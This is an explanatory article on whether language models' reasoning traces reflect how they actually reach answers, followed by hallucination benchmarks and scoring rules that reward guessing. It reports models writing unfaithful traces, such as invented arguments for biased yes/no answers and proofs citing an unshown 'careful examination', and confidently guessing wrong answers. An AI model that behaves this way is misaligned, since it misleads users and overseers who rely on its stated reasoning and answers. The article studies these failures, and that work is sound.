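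Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. Models also relied less on traces for easier sums. This makes sense if a model uses the trace mainly for problems it can't solve directly.

A trace can also determine the answer without making it more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the trace influenced the answer more than on any other test except algebra, yet it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Rewording the traces made little difference to accuracy, which suggests the model wasn't storing useful information in its choice of words. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, unlike the filler that later helped Gemini recall facts.

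### Opposite questions, same answer

These tests alter the prompt or the trace, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one film was released later than another, and separately asked the same question with the two things swapped, so one answer should be yes and the other no.

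The Ajay River is in India, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly said no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that the comparison isn't meaningful for places on different continents. It wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts.

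The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the mistakes fit a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
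| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0.04% |

Thinking reduced the number of unfaithful pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two, though abstention may explain part of the drop. With a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, the model gave no definite answer in at least one of its ten attempts on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. For some questions, the model declined to answer after a shorter trace but invented reasons for a yes or a no in a longer one.

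The lowest rates are also hard to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, meaning a model could defend the same answer to both questions. Ambiguity alone could therefore produce a rate below 2%.

For models with higher rates, faulty recall is another possible explanation. A change of wording might lead a model to recall a different release date for the same film and then reason honestly from the wrong date. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, about half of the unfaithful pairs had different facts but the same argument. But about 18% had the same facts and a different argument, as in the river example, and faulty recall can't easily explain those. The researchers also found signs of the lean towards yes or no in models' internal states before the reasoning began.

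In a second experiment, the researchers looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem was to find the values of n for which a certain equation has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of numbers for n = 2. It then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. This conclusion is true, but the model hadn't shown any such examination. When they gave the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the step invalid.

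In all three pairs of models tested, the reasoning model's correct answers contained such shortcuts less often than the ordinary model's. Even so, a reader who trusts a proof because its conclusion is right could be mistaken about how the model reached it. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for confirming that it is correct.

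### Traces about a different maze

It is hard to check whether every step of a trace is valid when the trace is in ordinary language. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a 30-by-30 maze, a correct path, and a trace recording how a standard search program had explored the maze. Another program could check every step of the trace.

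For a second group of models, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze came with the search of an unrelated maze. These models learned to write a search of an unrelated maze and then a path through the maze they were given.

A model trained without traces found a path in 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. Models trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with traces from other mazes solved 83.3%. On another kind of maze, with looser, cave-like passages, models trained with correct traces solved 56.2% and those trained with unrelated ones solved 89.1%. The models evidently benefited from having a trace, but the trace didn't need to describe the problem. Training on a mix of correct and unrelated traces worked less well than training on either kind alone, so the consistency of the traces seems to have mattered more than whether they described the problem.

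The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths. On the cave-like mazes, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%. So when training rewards only the answer, the answers can improve while the stated reasoning gets worse.

Kambhampati and colleagues use such results to argue against treating traces as thoughts. The results are good evidence that a trace can be useful without being meaningful. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because these small models learned only mazes, and half of them learned from examples in which the trace gave no information about the path. In most of a chatbot's training text, later words do depend on earlier ones, and the altered television problem shows that the content of a trace can matter a great deal. But a test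 with Qwen3-8B, which had already learned language, gave largely similar results on mazes, so the concern isn't limited to tiny models.

### People's accounts of their own reasoning

People also give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to favour the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. A shopper who explains the choice by praising the knit is like a model that switches to the professor's answer and justifies it with an argument about chemistry.

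People deliberate and still misreport their reasons, so an inaccurate explanation doesn't show that a model has no slow thinking. It does undermine the common argument that models deliberate because their traces read like deliberation. The comparison with people is imperfect, because the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before answering and can be influenced by it.

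A trace may still be accurate even if the model had effectively settled on an answer before writing it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models that started with a strong belief mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, and that unfaithful traces were more common when the initial belief was weak. A model with a strong initial belief may write down good reasons for its answer, much as people do when they get the bat-and-ball problem right immediately and then check the sum.

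### One network or two

If slow thinking is a separate system, a model might reason better with a separate part for it. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such a design in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*. One network, corresponding to System 1, reads the question. A second network, corresponding to System 2, reads the first one's stored intermediate results and sends back vectors (lists of numbers), which the first network uses to write the answer.

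A pair of networks might do better than a single one just because it does more computation. The researchers therefore gave a single network the same number of extra vectors, which it learned during training, and compared it with the best version of the pair.

| Accuracy | Single network | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| School maths, GPT-2 | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| School maths, Qwen-3 | 38.5% | 38.6% |
| Five general tests, GPT-2 | 48.1% | 48.5% |
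| Five general tests, Qwen-3 | 40.7% | 49.4% |

The single network nearly matched the pair in two of the four comparisons, with half as many weights. The pair had a clear lead in the other two, GPT-2 on school maths and Qwen-3 on the general tests. A separate reasoning system ought to help most with maths, but the pair had no large lead there with Qwen-3. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that current pairs mostly add computation, and do so inefficiently.

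The vectors also largely duplicated one another. Adding a training penalty for similar vectors raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 51.1% to 62.6%, but in separate training on ordinary text the penalty made the model's predictions worse. So some division of labour among the vectors can help with reasoning, though it doesn't seem to arise by itself. The experiment shows that a second network isn't always needed, but the models were all small, and they exchanged vectors instead of writing out their reasoning, so it didn't test whether written reasoning helps.

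### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Two kinds of thinking might also exist within one network. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate them by asking 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. A model's accuracy when it answered directly counted as its knowledge. The change when it reasoned first counted as its reasoning ability, which is

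(wrong answers corrected − right answers lost) / all questions.

For Phi, a model with 14 billion weights, reasoning corrected wrong answers on 10.2% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 4.2%, a gain of 6 percentage points. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 13.8% and 17.7%, so accuracy fell. Averaged over the models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science.

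These results fit the general pattern that reasoning helps most with calculation, but subtracting one score from the other doesn't isolate reasoning. If a model adds two numbers in a single pass, its answer would count as knowledge even though the model calculated it. The gain from a trace that helps a model retrieve a stored fact would count as reasoning, and Calderon and colleagues found many such gains.

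Guessing can also look like overthinking on this measure. Reasoning led the smallest Llama model to change 52.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and correct 29.4% of its wrong answers. A model that guessed again at random among four options would lose 75% of its right answers and correct 25% of its wrong ones. The small model was partly guessing, so many of the right answers it lost may have been lucky guesses.

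Yang and colleagues also compared activity in each layer of the network during direct answers and reasoning. The lower layers behaved similarly, but the higher layers diverged. The researchers infer that knowledge is stored in the lower layers and reasoning happens in the higher ones. A simpler explanation is that the higher layers are closer to the output. Writing an option letter and starting a sentence require different next tokens, so the higher layers would differ even if the model wasn't reasoning in either case.

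Hu and colleagues describe other evidence against a separate reasoning mechanism. Reasoning models appear to use about as much of their network's depth for each token as the ordinary models they came from, and their improvement comes from the longer text they write. Ordinary models already contain internal patterns that can produce backtracking. On this account, training to reason mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already had.

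### Where the analogy holds

Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 thinking by its autonomy. A language model's direct answers fit this definition, since the network computes the next token automatically whenever it receives text. But it computes every token of a reasoning trace in the same way, and no separate part of the network takes over after a first answer. Autonomy therefore doesn't distinguish direct answers from written reasoning as it distinguishes fast from slow thinking in people.

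Working memory is the closest match. A trace can hold intermediate results and suppositions. It has much more room than a person's working memory, more like a sheet of paper, but is less reliable at keeping suppositions apart from beliefs. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote that John Mylopoulos was "maybe" elected in 2005, the guess gradually became its answer.

The analogy is weaker for effort. People avoid hard thinking because it is unpleasant and takes up limited attention. A model has no known reluctance of this kind, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. Trace length is at best a rough measure of how much work a problem needs. In one of the maze models, the rank correlation between trace length and difficulty was 0.98 on familiar mazes but only 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind.

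Models seem able to detect that a first answer is doubtful. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models' internal states carried information about whether an answer was correct, and in which reasoning models distinguished hard problems from easy ones in their early layers. Models have more trouble acting on the doubt, and when they re-examine an answer in a trace, they mostly confirm it. This resembles people who feel less confident about a tempting wrong answer but give it anyway.

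In people, a conflict between intuitions may be what starts deliberation. For a language model, the decision often lies with a user or a separate router. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, instead trained one small model to choose for itself between answering directly and reasoning. In training, a correct answer earned a bonus, which the researchers multiplied by

exp(−αT/τ)

if the model had reasoned first. T is the number of tokens in the response, τ is the average number the original model used on that problem, and α is 0.9 times the share of attempts the original model got right. A direct answer earned the full bonus. On a problem the original model always solved, a response of average length kept only 41% of the bonus. On one it solved a tenth of the time, the response kept 91%. The model therefore had an incentive to save its reasoning for hard problems.

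The model solved 56% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in three attempts, up from 46%, and used 28% fewer tokens. It also became more accurate on easier school problems, but its responses there grew from 590 tokens to 1,052. Another model trained on the same problems without this bonus did slightly better on the AIME with even fewer tokens. The experiment shows that a model can learn to decide when to deliberate, but not that this choice made its answers more accurate. The decision resembles De Neys's account in one way, because the model makes it quickly, before any slow thinking begins.

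The analogy also partly holds for how slow skills become fast. Researchers have trained models to answer directly some questions they previously had to reason through, though this failed for school mathematics. Hu and colleagues describe a related result, in which training a model on traces that re-examine their answers made its first attempt more accurate, even though the model rarely changed that answer when it re-examined it. People learn as they solve problems, whereas a chatbot's reasoning becomes faster only if developers train it again.

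### The best case for the analogy

Defenders of the analogy can reply that dual-process theory doesn't require two machines. Evans and Stanovich distinguish the two types of process by whether they use working memory. By that standard, one network could have both, since it can answer in a single pass or write down intermediate results and use them. Theorists have shown, under a widely believed assumption, that no transformer can solve certain problems for inputs of every length without writing out intermediate steps, whereas psychologists have no comparable proof about people.

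This argument is good for long calculations, where the answer depends on the written steps. It is much weaker for a science question that the model would have answered the same way without a trace, or for a fact that meaningless filler helps it recall. Two traces can look equally well reasoned when only one of them contributes to the answer, so researchers have to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

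## What tests of released models report

When companies release a model, they often publish how many factual questions it got right and wrong. These figures describe models that people use, but most compare one finished model with another, so they rarely show the effect of reasoning.

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both made more false claims about people than o1, an earlier reasoning model. The results appear in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which describes its safety tests. The tests included SimpleQA and PersonQA, which is OpenAI's set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

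| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA, remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| SimpleQA, remainder | 9% | 0% | 1% |

The remainder is the percentage left after subtracting a model's right and wrong answers from 100%. This calculation is valid only if OpenAI computed both percentages from all the questions. OpenAI described both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if it had counted only those, right and wrong answers would add up to 100% for every model, and they don't. If the assumption is correct, the remainder consists mostly of questions that the model declined to answer.

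OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims than o1, and so makes more true claims and more false ones. Consistent with this, o3 answered about 92% of the questions on PersonQA and o1 about 63%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. If the two models did equally well on the questions that o1 answered, o3 was right on only 41% of the extra ones, whereas o1 was right on 75% of the questions it attempted. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when individual models reasoned for longer.

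Making more claims can't fully explain o4-mini's results, because it gave fewer right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o4-mini's small size, since smaller models know less about the world. It also said that understanding the difference between o1 and o3 would take more research.

Neither comparison tests the effect of deliberation, because all three models reason before answering and they differ in their weights and training. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have shared further details of the test, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how typical its questions are.

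### Why a test can reward guessing

o3 does better than o1 on both tests if only accuracy counts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models are scored this way, and that this helps explain why models keep guessing. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Many tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess at a birthday loses no points and occasionally earns one. Of two models with the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher on such a test than one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

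Kalai and colleagues trace false statements to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others.

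Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance about such facts, but a developer who wants high scores on ordinary tests has a reason not to. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main tests are scored. They think a few new specialised tests of hallucination wouldn't outweigh all the others that penalise abstention.

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a chance p of being right can expect

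p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, provided that its confidence is well calibrated.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering with 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

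Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of zero, at which any guess that might be right is worth making. On PersonQA, about 41% of o3's extra answers were right, so it beats o1 at thresholds below that and loses at higher ones. With a threshold of 50%, o1 would score 31 points per 100 questions and o3 would score 26.

This arithmetic shows which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not how much published tests influence the way developers train models. Kirichenko and colleagues' results for Tülu 3 suggest that rewards during training do matter.

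### Penalising wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test with a threshold of 50% in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer without search or documents, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score, called the Omniscience Index, is

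100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions.

A partly right answer counts as neither right nor wrong, but is still included in the number of questions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. Only three of the 36 models in the paper scored above zero.

The table below adds later results from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, including figures for GPT-5.5 from around April 2026 and for Claude Fable 5.1 from the *AA-Omniscience* page in early September 2026. Brackets show reasoning-effort settings. Some figures are calculated from the others, so they are approximate.

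| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Index | Wrong, as a share of answers that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |

Claude 4.1 Opus led the index, although GPT-5 got slightly more questions right. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% of the questions right but scored above GPT-5 because it got only 22% wrong. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third.

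The last column is what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. It leaves out the questions a model got right, so it can rise even when the model gives fewer wrong answers. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 31% to 24% of all questions, but the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 73%. The newer model answered many more questions correctly, but it declined a smaller share of the rest.

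A very low rate can be equally misleading. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, was from MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion weights. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question. By this definition, and if the remainders above are right, o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA would be about 80% instead of 33%, and o1's about 30% instead of 16%.

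GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026 but the third-highest index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). The article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* describes it as knowing more than its peers but admitting ignorance less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most 56% right and at most about 23% wrong, compared with 37% wrong for GPT-5.5.

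The best index score rose from 4.8 in the original paper to 44 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led. Much of the rise came from models getting more questions right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains an early jump to 13 the same way. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro was 14 percentage points more accurate than the previous leader, while hallucination rates remained high. Newer models may have stored more facts or become better at retrieving them, but the index can't distinguish between the two. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so earlier and later scores aren't comparable.

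Size and general ability explain only part of the differences. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models tended to get more questions right but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Some models that did well on tests of general ability, such as gpt-oss-120b, did poorly on the index because they guessed so often.

### More knowledge or more answers

Google's FACTS leaderboard shows how much readiness to answer can differ between models from one company. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues tested 15 models on four kinds of factual task. One part, FACTS Parametric, which Zhao and colleagues also drew on, has 2,104 questions to answer from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains all the answers, so they were probably in the models' training data.

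| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 69.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% |

The figures for wrong answers are the remainder after the other two columns, so they may include a few replies that the grader couldn't classify. The main ranking uses accuracy, which puts o3 just above GPT-5 and o4-mini above GPT-5 mini. But per 100 questions, o4-mini got 4 more right than GPT-5 mini and 53 more wrong. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-5 mini would score about zero and o4-mini about −49. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that guessing is the best way to maximise accuracy, and report abstentions separately.

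The two smaller models also complicate Kalai and colleagues' argument. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini only a few months after o4-mini, when many tests still rewarded guessing, but GPT-5 mini declined to answer over six times as many questions. The incentive to guess evidently doesn't prevent a developer from releasing a cautious model.

Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained, but it still gave fewer wrong answers than o3 or GPT-5 because it got many more questions right. Stored knowledge can matter more than whether a model reasons. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, got 51.5% of the questions right, over twice as many as o4-mini, a small reasoning model. o4-mini may never have stored most of these facts, so the gap doesn't show that reasoning hurts recall.

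These error rates are higher than we should expect on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer correctly. They also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose the original answers and grade the replies, which might have favoured Google's models. But three people checked each question and answer, and a panel of graders from Google, OpenAI and xAI produced the same ranking, so biased grading probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead.

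### With and without search

Many released models can search the web, so their wrong answers may come from a poor search rather than from missing knowledge. FACTS Search gives every model the same search engine and has 1,884 questions, many of which require several facts. GPT-5 mini got 67.9% right and 9.6% wrong, although it answered only 16% correctly from memory on the other test. GPT-5 got 77.7% right and 13.2% wrong.

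The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helped. But the rankings suggest that recalling facts and finding them are partly separate abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest accuracy from memory but ranked thirteenth out of 15 with search, while GPT-5 mini ranked fourteenth from memory and seventh with search. A company could make the same model look reliable or unreliable by choosing which result to publish.

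Scores on short questions also don't measure how easily a user would notice a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that reasoning models often write better-organised and more persuasive responses, which can make their false statements harder to detect. Two models with the same error rate could therefore mislead people to different degrees.

### The same model at two settings

Artificial Analysis tests some models at more than one effort setting. This is the closest that its leaderboard comes to a test of deliberation.

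| Model | Measure | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high and xhigh | Right answers | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh and max | Right answers | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high and xhigh | Index | 44 | 43 |

More effort changed the result by about one point each time, sometimes for the worse. Because the figures are rounded, the true differences could be close to zero or close to two points. These results are consistent with the controlled experiments, in which accuracy on recall questions changed little once a model was already reasoning.

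These settings are all near the top of the range, so they don't show the effect of the first few hundred tokens of reasoning, where Zhao and colleagues found most of the gain for GPT-5. The Claude results also used adaptive reasoning, in which the model sets how much it reasons on each question, so a higher setting may not always have produced a much longer trace. The leaderboard also lists a fallback for Claude Fable 5.1, so another model probably answered some of the questions.

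The index, like the F-score, can stay the same when a model's willingness to answer changes. If extra effort led a model to attempt ten more questions and it got five right and five wrong, the index wouldn't change.
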